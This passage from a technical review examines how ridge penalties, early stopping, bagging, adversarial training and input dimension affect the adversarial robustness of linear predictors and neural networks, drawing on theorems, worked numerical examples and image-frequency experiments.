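The gain in the last row comes from the unequal variances. If every input has variance 1, Xing and colleagues show that the best predictor is a rescaled version of the true rule. It equals the true rule for budgets up to 0.80 and zero for budgets of 1.25 or more. Its improvement over the better of those two choices is greatest at $\varepsilon=1$, where both have an adversarial risk of 1 if the true coefficients have length 1. Halving every true coefficient lowers the adversarial risk to 0.90 and raises the standard risk from 0 to 0.25. This trade-off is worse than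 the one for the thermometers, where raising the standard risk by 0.01 divides the adversarial risk by 28.

In practice, $w$ and the covariance are unknown, so Xing and colleagues propose a two-stage estimator that first estimates both by standard methods and then puts the estimates into the ridge formula. On the two-sensor data, least squares gives coefficients of 1 and 10, and the second stage shrinks them to 0.99 and 0.099. It does this whether the 10 is an accident or a real effect, which is correct in both cases when the readings are falsified.

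The estimator's adversarial risk provably approaches the optimum, relative to the variance of the labels, when $d\log n/n$ goes to zero. The proof assumes that the smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero, so the guarantee covers neither interpolation nor directions whose variance shrinks toward zero as the data grow. The best robust coefficients are hard to estimate even from noiseless labels, because they depend on the covariance, which the analyst must also estimate. The worst-case squared error in estimating these coefficients is at least of order $d\|w\|^2/n$. More unlabeled inputs would help estimate the covariance.

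### Stopping gradient descent early

Gradient descent from zero is also a filter. With very small steps and unlimited data, the coefficient at time $t$ is $(1-e^{-t\mu_i})w_i$, while ridge regression with $\lambda=1/t$ gives $\frac{t\mu_i}{1+t\mu_i}w_i$. Both functions rise from zero to one, and they cross one half at nearly the same place. Scetbon and Dohmatob turn this resemblance into a guarantee for Euclidean attacks. The argument has three steps:

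- The coefficient error of gradient descent is never larger than that of ridge regression along any direction, because $e^{-x}\le1/(1+x)$.
- Its coefficients are at most 1.2985 times as long, so its adversarial risk is at most that of ridge regression against a budget 1.2985 times as large.
- Multiplying the budget by 1.2985 multiplies the adversarial risk by at most $1.2985^2\approx1.6862$.

Some ridge predictor is optimal, so stopping training at the right time comes within a factor of 1.6862 of the optimum. It is best to train to convergence when the adversary's budget is below the lower threshold, and not to train at all when it is above the upper threshold.

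The factor is a worst case and looks pessimistic. For the thermometers, stopping at $t=100$ gives coefficients of 1 and 0.0995 and an adversarial risk of 0.0358, less than one per cent above the optimum. In the two-dimensional simulations that Scetbon and Dohmatob plot, the best early stop coincides with the true optimum.

The theorem guarantees only that a good stopping time exists. Finding it requires either the true coefficients or both held-out data and a realistic attack. Assuming unlimited data also removes label noise, the usual reason for stopping early. With noisy labels, an attack can make it worth stopping even earlier, as in Peng and Yang's car-mileage experiment.

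For attacks in other norms, early stopping can be arbitrarily bad. Scetbon and Dohmatob give an example with two inputs of variance 1 and true coefficients $1/\sqrt m$ and 1. The attacker's budget is

$$\frac{\delta_1^2}{m}+m\,\delta_2^2\le\varepsilon^2,$$

which allows a shift of $\varepsilon\sqrt m$ in the first input but only $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$ in the second. The sensible predictor ignores the first input. This costs $1/m$ in standard risk and leaves the attacker an effect of $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$, so the adversarial risk goes to zero as $m$ grows. Gradient descent can't find this predictor. The variances are equal, so it learns both coefficients at the same relative speed, and every predictor on its path is a multiple of the true rule. With $m=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the best stopping time gives an adversarial risk of 0.91, while dropping the first input gives 0.036.

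Rescaling the inputs fixes this. If the analyst divides the first input by $\sqrt m$ and multiplies the second by $\sqrt m$, the attacker's budget becomes an ordinary Euclidean one. For $m=100$, the new variances are 0.01 and 100, and the true coefficients become 1 and 0.1. The input that the attacker can move furthest is now a weak direction, so gradient descent learns its coefficient ten thousand times more slowly than the other, and early stopping leaves it out. The factor of 1.6862 then applies again. For a general budget $\delta^\top B\,\delta\le\varepsilon^2$, the analyst multiplies the inputs by $B^{1/2}$. A direction therefore counts as weak if its variance is small compared with how far the attacker can move the input along it, and a method that uses only the variance can miss such directions.

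### When no penalty keeps the interpolator's accuracy

In the million-direction example, one penalty gave a standard risk of 0.009 and an adversarial risk of 0.048. Hao and Zhang prove that for other data no ridge penalty does so well. Write $R(\lambda)$ and $R_{\text{adv}}(\lambda)$ for the two risks of ridge regression, so that $R(0)$ is the interpolator's standard risk. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, with noise well above the built-in penalty and a further condition on the signal, every choice of $\lambda$ satisfies

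$$\frac{R(\lambda)}{\|w\|^2R(0)}+\frac{R_{\text{adv}}(\lambda)}{\varepsilon^2}\to\infty$$

as $n$ grows.

If the standard risk stays within a constant multiple of $\|w\|^2R(0)$, the adversarial risk must therefore go to infinity. (Just after the theorem, the paper draws this conclusion for a first ratio that tends to infinity, but the formula gives it for a ratio that stays bounded.) Conversely, if the adversarial risk stays bounded and $\|w\|$ doesn't shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, the standard risk must fall more slowly than the interpolator's, though it can still fall to zero. Hao and Zhang's summary that the two risks "cannot be simultaneously small" is therefore stronger than the theorem.

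The proof treats three ranges of $\lambda$. A penalty below $S/n$ changes the interpolator too little to shorten its coefficients. A penalty above the largest eigenvalue removes so much of the true rule that the standard risk stays at a fixed fraction of the variance of the true values. For much of the range in between, up to constant factors, the average squared length satisfies

$$R(\lambda)\;\mathbb E\|\hat w\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda^2}\Bigl(\sum_{\mu_i\le\lambda}\mu_iw_i^2\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{\mu_i\le\lambda}\mu_i\Bigr).$$

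The first sum is the part of the true values that the penalty filters out, and the second measures how much noise the fit can pick up in the same directions. If both are large, a low standard risk requires a long coefficient vector.

The condition on the signal makes sure that both are large. It has three parts:

1. The signal extends far enough down the list of eigenvectors. Hao and Zhang measure this by a cross effective rank,
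$$s_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\mu_iw_i^2\right)\left(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\right)}{\|w\|^2\mu_{k+1}^2},$$
and require it to reach $n\sqrt{\max(k^*/n,\,n/R_{k^*})}$ at some $k$ below $k^*$, the number of strong directions.
2. Raising $\lambda$ from the top of the tail to a much larger eigenvalue multiplies the loss of signal without limit.
3. The noise is small enough for the data to determine the coefficients on the strongest directions.

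In one of their examples, the eigenvalues fall roughly as $1/i$ and the squared true coefficients as $1/(i\log^2(i+1))$, with a noise variance of $n^{-1/4}$. The eigenvalues have no gap at which to put the penalty, and every direction carries some signal. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the interpolator's standard risk falls as $n^{-1/2}$ while its squared length grows as $n^{1/4}$. Keeping the length bounded requires a penalty of about $n^{-3/8}$, and the standard risk then falls only as $n^{-3/8}$. With a hundred million examples, the interpolator has a standard risk of about 0.0001 and a squared length of about 100. Ridge regression can reduce the squared length to about 1, at a standard risk of about 0.001. That risk is ten times the interpolator's, so the theorem applies, but it is still low enough that an analyst could be happy with the result.

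The theorem does not apply to the million-direction example because the signal lies entirely on one strong direction. The cross effective rank is 11 at $k=0$ and zero from $k=1$ onwards, but it would have to reach about 32 for the theorem to apply. A penalty of 0.09 lies between the strong eigenvalue of 1 and the weak eigenvalues of 0.00001, and the directions it suppresses carry only noise.

This escape isn't an accident of the sample size. Suppose $n$ grows, the tail variance stays at 10 and the number of weak directions grows as $n^2$. The interpolator's standard risk is then about $2/n$, and its adversarial risk goes to infinity. A total penalty of $\sqrt{10/n}$ keeps the squared length along the weak directions at 1 and gives a standard risk of about $11/n$. That is five or six times the interpolator's risk at every large sample size, so neither term in the theorem's sum diverges. (If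 the tail variance grew with $n$ instead, the ratio of the standard risks could grow too, even with the signal on a single direction. Hao and Zhang present their conditions as sufficient only.)

### Dropping components, bagging and adversarial training

An analyst can also drop weak components instead of shrinking them. Hao and Zhang note that when the eigenvalues or the true coefficients fall quickly, a fit on the first few components can be robust and have a standard risk that falls quickly, a combination that may be impossible with any ridge penalty. They object that the analyst rarely knows enough about the eigenvalues to choose the cutoff.

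In the million-direction example the choice is easy, because one sample eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. Its eigenvector is close to the true strong direction, with only about one per cent of its squared length along the weak directions. Least squares on this single component does better than any ridge penalty, because it can ignore the weak directions without shrinking the strong coefficient.

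The usual cutoff depends only on variance, so it drops low-variance components even when they are useful for prediction. Scetbon and Dohmatob derive a cutoff that also uses the coefficients, for uncorrelated inputs and an attacker who can change every input by up to $\varepsilon$. Their rule moves each true coefficient towards zero by $\varepsilon t/\mu_i$, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that, where $\mu_i$ is the input's variance and $t$ is the resulting predictor's ordinary error $\sqrt R$. The predictor's adversarial risk is within a factor of 1.1124 of the lowest possible. For two such inputs with variances of 1 and 0.0001, true coefficients of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rule reduces the high-variance coefficient by about 0.001 and sets the low-variance one to zero, because that coefficient would have to exceed about 10 to be kept. The rule requires the true coefficients,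 which the analyst has to estimate in practice.

Bagging shrinks coefficients without an explicit penalty. The analyst fits a minimum-norm predictor to each of many random subsamples and averages the coefficients. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Ensemble linear interpolators*, study a version that keeps each example with probability $\theta$. For inputs of equal variance and a fixed ratio $d/n>\theta$, they prove that in the limit of large samples and many subsamples, the average coincides with ridge regression at

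$$\lambda=(1-\theta)\left(\frac{d}{n\theta}-1\right).$$

Each predictor fits its own subsample exactly, but any one example is missing from a share $1-\theta$ of the subsamples, so the average doesn't fit it exactly. When $d>n$, lowering $\theta$ from one towards zero produces every penalty from zero upwards.

The classical bootstrap draws $n$ examples with replacement, so each sample includes about 63 per cent of the original examples. At $d/n=2$, this corresponds to $\lambda\approx0.80$. When the true coefficients have length 1, the noise variance is 0.2 and $\varepsilon=0.4$, Wu and Sun's limits for the standard risk and the squared length give an adversarial risk of 1.26 for the interpolator and 0.94 for the bagged predictor. Always predicting zero gives 1. (These figures follow their definition of adversarial risk, which excludes label noise, although their printed formula includes it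 in the last term.) Bagging also lowers the standard risk, from 0.70 to 0.63.

Wu and Sun analyse adversarial risk only for equal variances, but the same reasoning applies to the million-direction example. Using subsamples of 100 of the 1,000 examples raises the built-in penalty on the strong coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and averaging cuts the effect of each label's noise to a tenth. Both changes match those from ridge regression with $\lambda=0.09$. On the two sensors, bagging does almost nothing because each subsample has far more examples than inputs. Each fit is therefore ordinary least squares, and averaging hardly shrinks the noise coefficient on the difference. Wu and Sun prove that, in the corresponding limit, bagging has no effect on the standard risk when $d/n<\theta$.

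Adversarial training also shortens the coefficients, but only once its budget exceeds the threshold below which it returns the interpolator. In the million-direction example, that threshold is about 0.03. Training with the attacker's own budget of 0.1 exceeds it, yet an approximate solution to the training problem has a squared length of 42, far above what ridge regression achieves, again because fitting noise lowers the adversarial loss on the training inputs. When the training budget is doubled to 0.2, exact fitting no longer lowers that loss for nearly all the labels, and the squared length falls to about 1.1.

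For the million-direction example and an attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard risk | Squared length | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.002 | 101 | 1.09 |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.1 | 0.002 | 42 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 0.056 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda=0.09$ | 0.009 | 1.8 | 0.048 |
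| Bagging, subsamples of 100 | 0.009 | 1.8 | 0.048 |
| Least squares on the strongest component | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.016 |
| True rule | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |

Dropping components works best in this example because all of the signal is on the strongest component and a wide gap separates that component from the rest. If the label depended on a weak direction instead, the single-component fit would miss that effect however much data it had. Ridge regression can eventually recover the effect if the analyst reduces the penalty as the sample grows.

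## What more input dimensions do

Adding inputs can make a minimum-norm fit either more or less sensitive. The effect depends on how much variance the new inputs have and on whether the attacker's budget limits the total shift or the shift in each input.

### Inputs of equal variance

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, and let $\gamma=d/n$. Hastie and colleagues give the average squared length of the minimum-norm coefficients when $n$ and $d$ grow at a fixed ratio. The signal part is $\|w\|^2$ for $\gamma<1$ and $\|w\|^2/\gamma$ for $\gamma>1$. The noise part is

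$$\sigma^2\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for }\gamma<1,\qquad \sigma^2\frac{1}{\gamma-1}\ \text{ for }\gamma>1 .$$

Because every variance is 1, label noise adds the same amount to the standard risk.

Ribeiro and Schön put these limits into their bounds on adversarial risk. The risk climbs to a peak at $d=n$ and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Their simulations with 300 examples, $\|w\|^2=2$ and $\sigma=1$ follow the bounds closely. For those values, Gaussian inputs and $\varepsilon=2$, the limits are:

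| $d/n$ | Smallest non-zero sample eigenvalue | Noise part of squared length | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 1 | 1.0 | 18.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 9 | 9.0 | 85 |
| 1.1 | 0.0024 | 10 | 10.2 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

The population has no low-variance directions here, so the peak comes entirely from the sample. Near $d=n$, some sample eigenvalues are close to zero, and the fit divides noise by them.

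The effect also has a geometric explanation. To correct the prediction on one training example without changing the others, the coefficients must move along the part of that example's input that is perpendicular to all the other inputs. With 1,000 examples and 1,100 Gaussian input dimensions, this part has an average squared length of 101, compared with 1,100 for the whole input, so the correction requires a large change in the coefficients. With 10,000 dimensions, the average is 9,001 out of 10,000, and a much smaller change is enough.

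A modest ridge penalty removes the peak. At $d=n$, setting $\lambda=0.1$ holds the noise part to about $1.1\sigma^2$, where the unpenalized limit is infinite.

Ribeiro and Schön observe that having more inputs than examples can give a lower adversarial risk than having fewer, and the table shows the same pattern. But a predictor that always outputs zero has a risk of 2, which is lower than every risk in the table. The budget of 2 is two standard deviations in any direction, so a predictor has lower risk if it hardly responds to its inputs, and the interpolator approaches the zero predictor as $d/n$ grows. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the double descent remains, but the ranking changes, with ten examples per input giving an adversarial risk of 1.03 and ten inputs per example giving 2.60.

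Low-variance directions in the input distribution itself make the peak higher. In an appendix, Ribeiro and Schön give every pair of inputs the same correlation $r$, so all but one of the covariance eigenvalues equal $1-r$. This makes the noise part of the squared length $1/(1-r)$ times as large as with uncorrelated inputs, on both sides of the peak, but doesn't change the noise part of the standard risk. With $r=0.99$ and twice as many inputs as training examples, noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the standard risk and $100\sigma^2$ to the squared length.

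### The same total variance among more inputs

Now let each input have variance $1/d$, so that the total variance stays at 1 however many inputs there are. This amounts to dividing every input by $\sqrt d$. The minimum-norm fit multiplies every coefficient by $\sqrt d$ and makes the same predictions as before. For $d>n$, the noise part of the squared length becomes

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{d/n-1}=\frac{n\sigma^2}{1-n/d},$$

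which tends to $n\sigma^2$ instead of zero. With 1,000 examples and $\sigma=1$, the noise part is:

| $d/n$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input has variance 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| All inputs together have variance 1 | 500 | 8,100 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 1,111 | 1,010 |

The limit arises because, with very many input dimensions, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and have length close to 1. The fit is then approximately $\sum_k y_kx_k$, and its squared length is approximately the sum of the squared labels. Label noise contributes $n\sigma^2$ to this sum.

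Both rows describe the same predictor but differ in the attack. When each input has variance 1, a typical input has length $\sqrt d$, so a fixed Euclidean budget is a smaller fraction of that length as $d$ grows. A budget of 1 is 2.2 per cent of the length at $d=2{,}000$ and 0.3 per cent at $d=100{,}000$. When the total variance is fixed, this fraction stays the same.

Adding independent sensors is an example of the first situation if the attacker has a fixed total disturbance to divide among them. Increasing the resolution of pictures is closer to the second. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that if each pixel may change by a given amount, the Euclidean budget should grow as $\sqrt d$, which keeps the size of the disturbance constant relative to that of the picture.

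When inputs have unequal variances, their number can be a poor guide to the noise part of the squared length. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 inputs of variance 1, the predictor is exactly at the peak. Adding 100 more inputs of variance 1 lowers the noise part to about $10\sigma^2$. Adding a million inputs of variance 0.00001 instead lowers it to about $9.5\sigma^2$, because together they act like a ridge penalty of 0.01. Adding only one input of variance 0.00001 would barely lower it.

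### Attacks on every input at once

When the budget limits each input separately, the sensitivity is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is at least $\|\hat w\|$ and at most $\sqrt d\,\|\hat w\|$. Minimum-norm fits come close to the upper bound because they spread their coefficients over all the inputs. With Gaussian inputs and $d$ much larger than $n$, the coefficients resemble Gaussian draws, so the sum is about $0.80\sqrt d\,\|\hat w\|$.

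Ribeiro and Schön found this factor in simulations. They conjecture that, without label noise, the sum averages about $0.8\sqrt n\,\|w\|$ however many inputs there are. The conjecture is accurate when $d$ is much larger than $n$, but it can't be exact near $d=n$, where the noise-free fit recovers the true coefficients and all but one of them may be zero.

The two kinds of budget and the two ways of sharing variance give four different trends. With 1,000 examples and $\sigma=1$, the coefficients that come from noise alone let an attacker move the prediction by $\varepsilon$ times:

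| Variance | Budget limits | 2,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each input | the whole shift | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 for each input | each input | 36 | 27 | 25 |
| 1 in total | the whole shift | 45 | 33 | 32 |
| 1 in total | each input | 1,600 | 2,700 | 8,000 |

Only the effect in the last row grows without limit. That row combines a fixed budget per input with inputs whose standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. With 100,000 inputs, each has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so an attack with a budget of 0.01 can move every input by about three standard deviations. Ribeiro and Schön call such setups mismatched and point out that influential examples of high-dimensional vulnerability share the mismatch, which is often hidden in the argument. Dividing unit-variance inputs by $\sqrt{\log d}$ instead keeps the largest coordinate at about the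 same size, and the effect of a per-input attack then grows only as $\sqrt{\log d}$.

### Many weak readings of one quantity

One of these mismatched setups is Ribeiro and Schön's example, described earlier, in which every input is a weak guide to the label. Each input is

$$x_j=\frac{y+z_j}{\sqrt d},$$

where the label $y$ and the disturbances $z_j$ are independent standard normal variables. (The scaling constant printed in the paper appears to be inverted. This version keeps the typical length of the input constant, as the paper intends.) With $d=10{,}000$ and equal weights of $1/\sqrt d$, the mean squared error is 0.0001, yet a shift of 0.01 in every input moves the prediction by 1.

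The predictor uses only the strongest direction, so weak directions do not contribute to this. The shift has a total length of 1, which is not small compared with the length of a typical input, about 1.4.

If the label rose by 1, every input would rise by exactly 0.01. An attacker who adds 0.01 to every input therefore produces the inputs that would have accompanied a label one unit higher. Any predictor that is accurate on ordinary inputs must respond to this shift, whether or not it is linear and however it was fitted.

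As $d$ grows with the per-input budget fixed, the ordinary error goes to zero and the adversarial risk grows in proportion to $d$. With a million inputs, shifting each input by 0.01 moves the prediction by 10, but that shift is seven times each input's standard deviation. If the budget shrank in proportion to that standard deviation, the prediction would move by the same amount at every $d$.

Ribeiro and Schön extend the example to 20 hidden variables. Each input is a noisy mixture of these latent variables, and the label depends on them linearly. In this setting extra inputs help ordinary prediction, because each one carries new information about the same 20 quantities. With 200 training examples and $\varepsilon=0.1$, they find for the minimum-norm fit that:

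- The standard risk keeps falling as inputs are added beyond $d=n$, and becomes lower than with any $d$ below $n$.
- The risk under Euclidean attacks also keeps falling, whether they divide the inputs by $\sqrt d$ or by $\sqrt{\log d}$.
- The risk under per-input attacks grows linearly with $d$ when they divide by $\sqrt d$, and stays roughly constant when they divide by $\sqrt{\log d}$.

So the same fit can become more accurate, more robust to one attack and less robust to another. The size of the attack relative to the inputs explains much of the linear growth. At 2,000 inputs, dividing by $\sqrt d$ gives each input a standard deviation of about 0.03, so shifting every input by 0.1 moves each one by about three standard deviations. Dividing by $\sqrt{\log d}$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the same shift is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

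In a related experiment with 100 examples and inputs divided by $\sqrt d$, ridge regression did not stop the growth in the sum of absolute coefficients, whatever the penalty. Ridge limits the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector, but a vector of fixed length can have a larger sum of absolute values when it is spread over more inputs. The lasso and adversarial training with per-input shifts stopped the growth. However, Ribeiro and Schön report that the lasso's coefficients go to zero once there are enough inputs. With a fixed penalty, the attack then has no effect because the lasso's predictions no longer depend on the inputs.

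### The law of robustness

The linear results suggest that fitting noise exactly requires a steep function. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a version of this for very general classes of functions and concludes that fitting the data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting it. Steepness here means the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of Euclidean shift anywhere in the input space. For a linear predictor this is $\|\hat w\|$.

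Consider functions with $p$ adjustable parameters of bounded size, and labels between −1 and 1 with noise variance $\sigma^2>0$. For inputs with total variance about 1 spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, every function in the class that fits $n$ labels exactly has, with high probability,

$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\sigma\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. If the function fits only part of the noise, the bound shrinks in proportion to how far the training error falls below $\sigma^2$. Stopping training at the noise level avoids the bound altogether.

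The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. In high dimensions, such a function varies by only about $L/\sqrt d$ over typical inputs, which is the isoperimetry in the title. The chance that it matches $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ bounded parameters contains roughly $e^p$ functions that differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithms. For any of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the bound.

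A linear predictor has $p=d$, so the bound is $\|\hat w\|^2\ge\text{constant}\times n\sigma^2$. This agrees with the limit of $n\sigma^2$ for inputs with total variance 1. If each input has variance 1 instead, the squared length is $d$ times smaller, and the bound becomes $n\sigma^2/d$, which matches $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$ for large $\gamma$.

For the linear case, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, fit random ±1 labels with the minimum-norm rule and find that the squared length of the weight vector is at most $2n$ when $d$ is a large enough multiple of $n$. The exact limit for such labels is $n/(1-n/d)$.

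A bounded Lipschitz constant requires about $nd$ parameters, and a linear predictor has only $d$. Adding input dimensions doesn't help, because each one adds only one parameter and the ratio $d/p$ stays at 1. Nonlinear functions can have more parameters than input dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke give an example that uses $n(d+1)$ parameters to store every training input with its label and puts a smooth bump around each input. When the training inputs are far enough apart, this function fits all the labels with a bounded slope, so the lower bound of about $nd$ parameters can't be raised by much.

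The law is weak when the variances are very unequal, because its constant depends on the largest eigenvalue. In the million-direction example, the bound on the squared length of the coefficients is about 0.001 before constants, while the true value is about 100. The reciprocals of the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, which gave the diverging norm under benign overfitting, are far more informative there.

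Having many parameters is also only a necessary condition for a smooth fit. The theorem doesn't show that a large model will be smooth, or that training will find a smooth fit if one exists. A high Lipschitz constant need not mean a high adversarial risk, since a nonlinear function can be steep only in tiny regions that an attacker rarely reaches. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope, and they call the relation between their law and robust error on new data an open problem. A linear predictor has the same slope everywhere, so a high Lipschitz constant makes it sensitive at every input.

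They present their comparison with practice as speculative. For the 60,000 MNIST digits, they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts $nd$ between about one million and ten million. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, adversarially trained networks became accurate under attack once they had between 200,000 and three million parameters. The ranges overlap, but the assumed dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the experiment used per-pixel attacks, which the theorem does not cover. For the larger ImageNet dataset, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than robust networks had at the time.

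Later papers relax the assumptions:

- Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any bounded inputs, but their bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ loses the factor $\sqrt d$. They also prove a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for functions of any size, which matters only when the number of examples is exponentially large in $d$.
- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, claims a proof for two-layer networks without any limit on the weights, up to one logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that some limit is necessary with three layers.
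- *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further input distributions, predictors with several outputs and dependent examples.

None of these results gives linear predictors a way to fit noise smoothly.

### Growth with image size in neural networks

Before the law of robustness, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had traced vulnerability in high dimensions to the way people initialize networks. Their simplest case is one neuron connected to all $d$ pixels. With the standard starting weight variance of $1/d$, which keeps the output at a similar size whatever the number of inputs, the absolute weights add up to about $0.80\sqrt d$. A change of 0.01 in every pixel can move the output by 0.44 for a colour image 32 pixels wide and by 3.5 for one 256 pixels wide. Goodfellow and co-authors had earlier predicted growth in proportion to $d$, because they overlooked that individual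 weights shrink as inputs are added.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the $\sqrt d$ growth also occurs in deep networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The rate hardly depends on the architecture. Their theorem describes networks at initialization, so they tested trained networks separately. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same, but sensitivity grew as $\sqrt d$. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it.

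A minimum-norm linear predictor would show no such growth. If every pixel appears $m$ times, the fit divides each pixel's coefficient equally among its $m$ copies. The sum of the absolute coefficients stays the same, and so does the effect of a per-pixel attack. Something other than the data must therefore cause the growth in the trained networks.

Coefficients left over from initialization are one possible explanation, because the difference between two copies of a pixel never varies in the training data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and similarly propose that networks return to their initial behaviour away from the training data. The linear argument doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks, because they share weights between pixels.

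Haldar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about dimension but identify a different cause. In their model of two-layer networks trained to convergence, each cluster of data has a small random offset in the surplus dimensions, and the network learns to use these offsets. As the number of surplus dimensions grows, the smallest attack that changes the answer shrinks, and for per-coordinate attacks its size goes to zero. They estimate that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary locally in only about 13 to 38 dimensions.

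*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that, across several image datasets and network architectures, adversarial examples become easier to construct as input dimension grows. It does not determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes this.

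## Evidence from image data and neural networks

Applying the linear results to image classifiers requires three more conditions. Images must have low-variance directions, trained networks must be sensitive along them, and this sensitivity must arise in the way the linear theory describes. The evidence is strong for the first condition, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

### Why images have weak directions

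Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so their difference is a weak direction, like the difference between the two sensors. The discrete cosine transform extends this idea by writing the whole picture as a sum of wave patterns, which range from uniform grey through broad bands to pixel-scale checkerboards. These patterns are orthogonal unit vectors, and the variance along each one is its mean squared amplitude after subtracting the average picture. If every part of a picture has the same statistics, the patterns are also approximately the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

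In natural images, squared amplitude falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the spatial frequency. Ma and colleagues state this law for the amplitude itself, but it usually refers to the square. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the finest diagonal pattern has about 44 times the frequency of the coarsest wave, so its variance is about 1,900 times smaller. Ma and colleagues also found that energy was concentrated at low frequencies in several common image datasets.

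### Three optimizers with similar accuracy

Ma and colleagues trained classifiers on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs of objects. They used stochastic gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp, tried a wide range of step sizes for each, and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. They tested the networks on images with random noise and on images altered by worst-case attacks, which were bounded either in Euclidean norm or per pixel. The results are averages over three random starts.

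On each dataset, the three optimizers gave similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but the networks trained with stochastic gradient descent were the most robust to all three kinds of perturbation. Tests with vision transformers and with audio recordings gave similar results. The networks trained with Adam and RMSProp often had larger Lipschitz constants, which in a linear model would mean a longer coefficient vector.

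This comparison supports one part of the linear account. The data and the ordinary accuracy were nearly the same for all three optimizers, so neither can explain the difference in sensitivity. A model can place weight on directions in which the data don't vary, and its test accuracy will stay the same. But the comparison doesn't show which directions the less robust networks were sensitive to.

### Removing frequencies and adding noise to them

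To find out which patterns a classifier needs, Ma and colleagues removed some from the training images and tested the resulting networks on the original test images. In one version they removed the patterns with the smallest amplitudes, and in the other those with the highest frequencies. Accuracy stayed high even with more than half of the patterns removed.

A linear model would behave similarly, because the test images vary so little along the removed patterns that even wrong coefficients there add little to the standard risk.

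Ma and colleagues call the removed frequencies irrelevant, but the experiment does not establish this. Fine detail could carry some of the same information about the label as coarser patterns, so a network that can do without this detail might still use it when it is available.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues measured how networks trained on unmodified images respond to noise in each range of frequencies. They divided the patterns into ten bands, each with the same number of patterns, and added Gaussian noise of the same typical length to one band at a time. They drew ten noise samples for each test image and recorded the average drop in accuracy.

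Noise in the lowest of the ten frequency bands, numbered 0 to 9, had a similar effect whichever optimizer had trained the network. In networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the effect fell quickly to almost nothing at higher frequencies. Networks trained with Adam or RMSProp responded more to noise in the higher bands, to a degree that depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they were highly vulnerable to noise in bands 5 to 7.

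These results agree with the analysis of sign gradient descent, in which training adds weight to patterns that the data hardly contain. The networks trained with stochastic gradient descent barely responded to changes along the data's lowest-variance directions, so networks are not always sensitive to such changes.

Random noise is weaker than a worst-case attack, however. In a linear model, both would rank the bands in the same order. Each band of a 32-by-32 image has about 102 patterns per colour channel, so the worst shift within any band would change the prediction about $\sqrt{102}\approx10$ times as much as typical noise of the same length. In a neural network, this factor can differ between bands and between images, and classification accuracy also depends on how close each image is to a decision boundary. An attack confined to one band at a time would be a more direct test.

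### A theorem for very wide networks

Hao and Zhang extend their linear theorem on benign overfitting to a network with $d$ inputs and one layer of $m$ hidden units,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt{md}}\sum_{j=1}^m u_j\max(0,\theta_j\cdot x),$$

where every weight $u_j$ and every entry of $\theta_j$ starts as a standard Gaussian draw. They replace the network with the linear approximation that holds when training barely moves the weights. Gradient descent then finds the smallest change in the weights that fits every noisy label exactly. This is again a minimum-norm interpolator, with the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights in place of the inputs.

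The attacker can change only the raw input $x$ and not the gradients directly, but the theorem shows that this doesn't protect the interpolator. If $T$ is the total variance of the inputs and $S$ is the tail variance, then with high probability

$$R_{\text{adv}}\;\ge\;\text{constant}\times\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\,\frac{nS}{T^2}.$$

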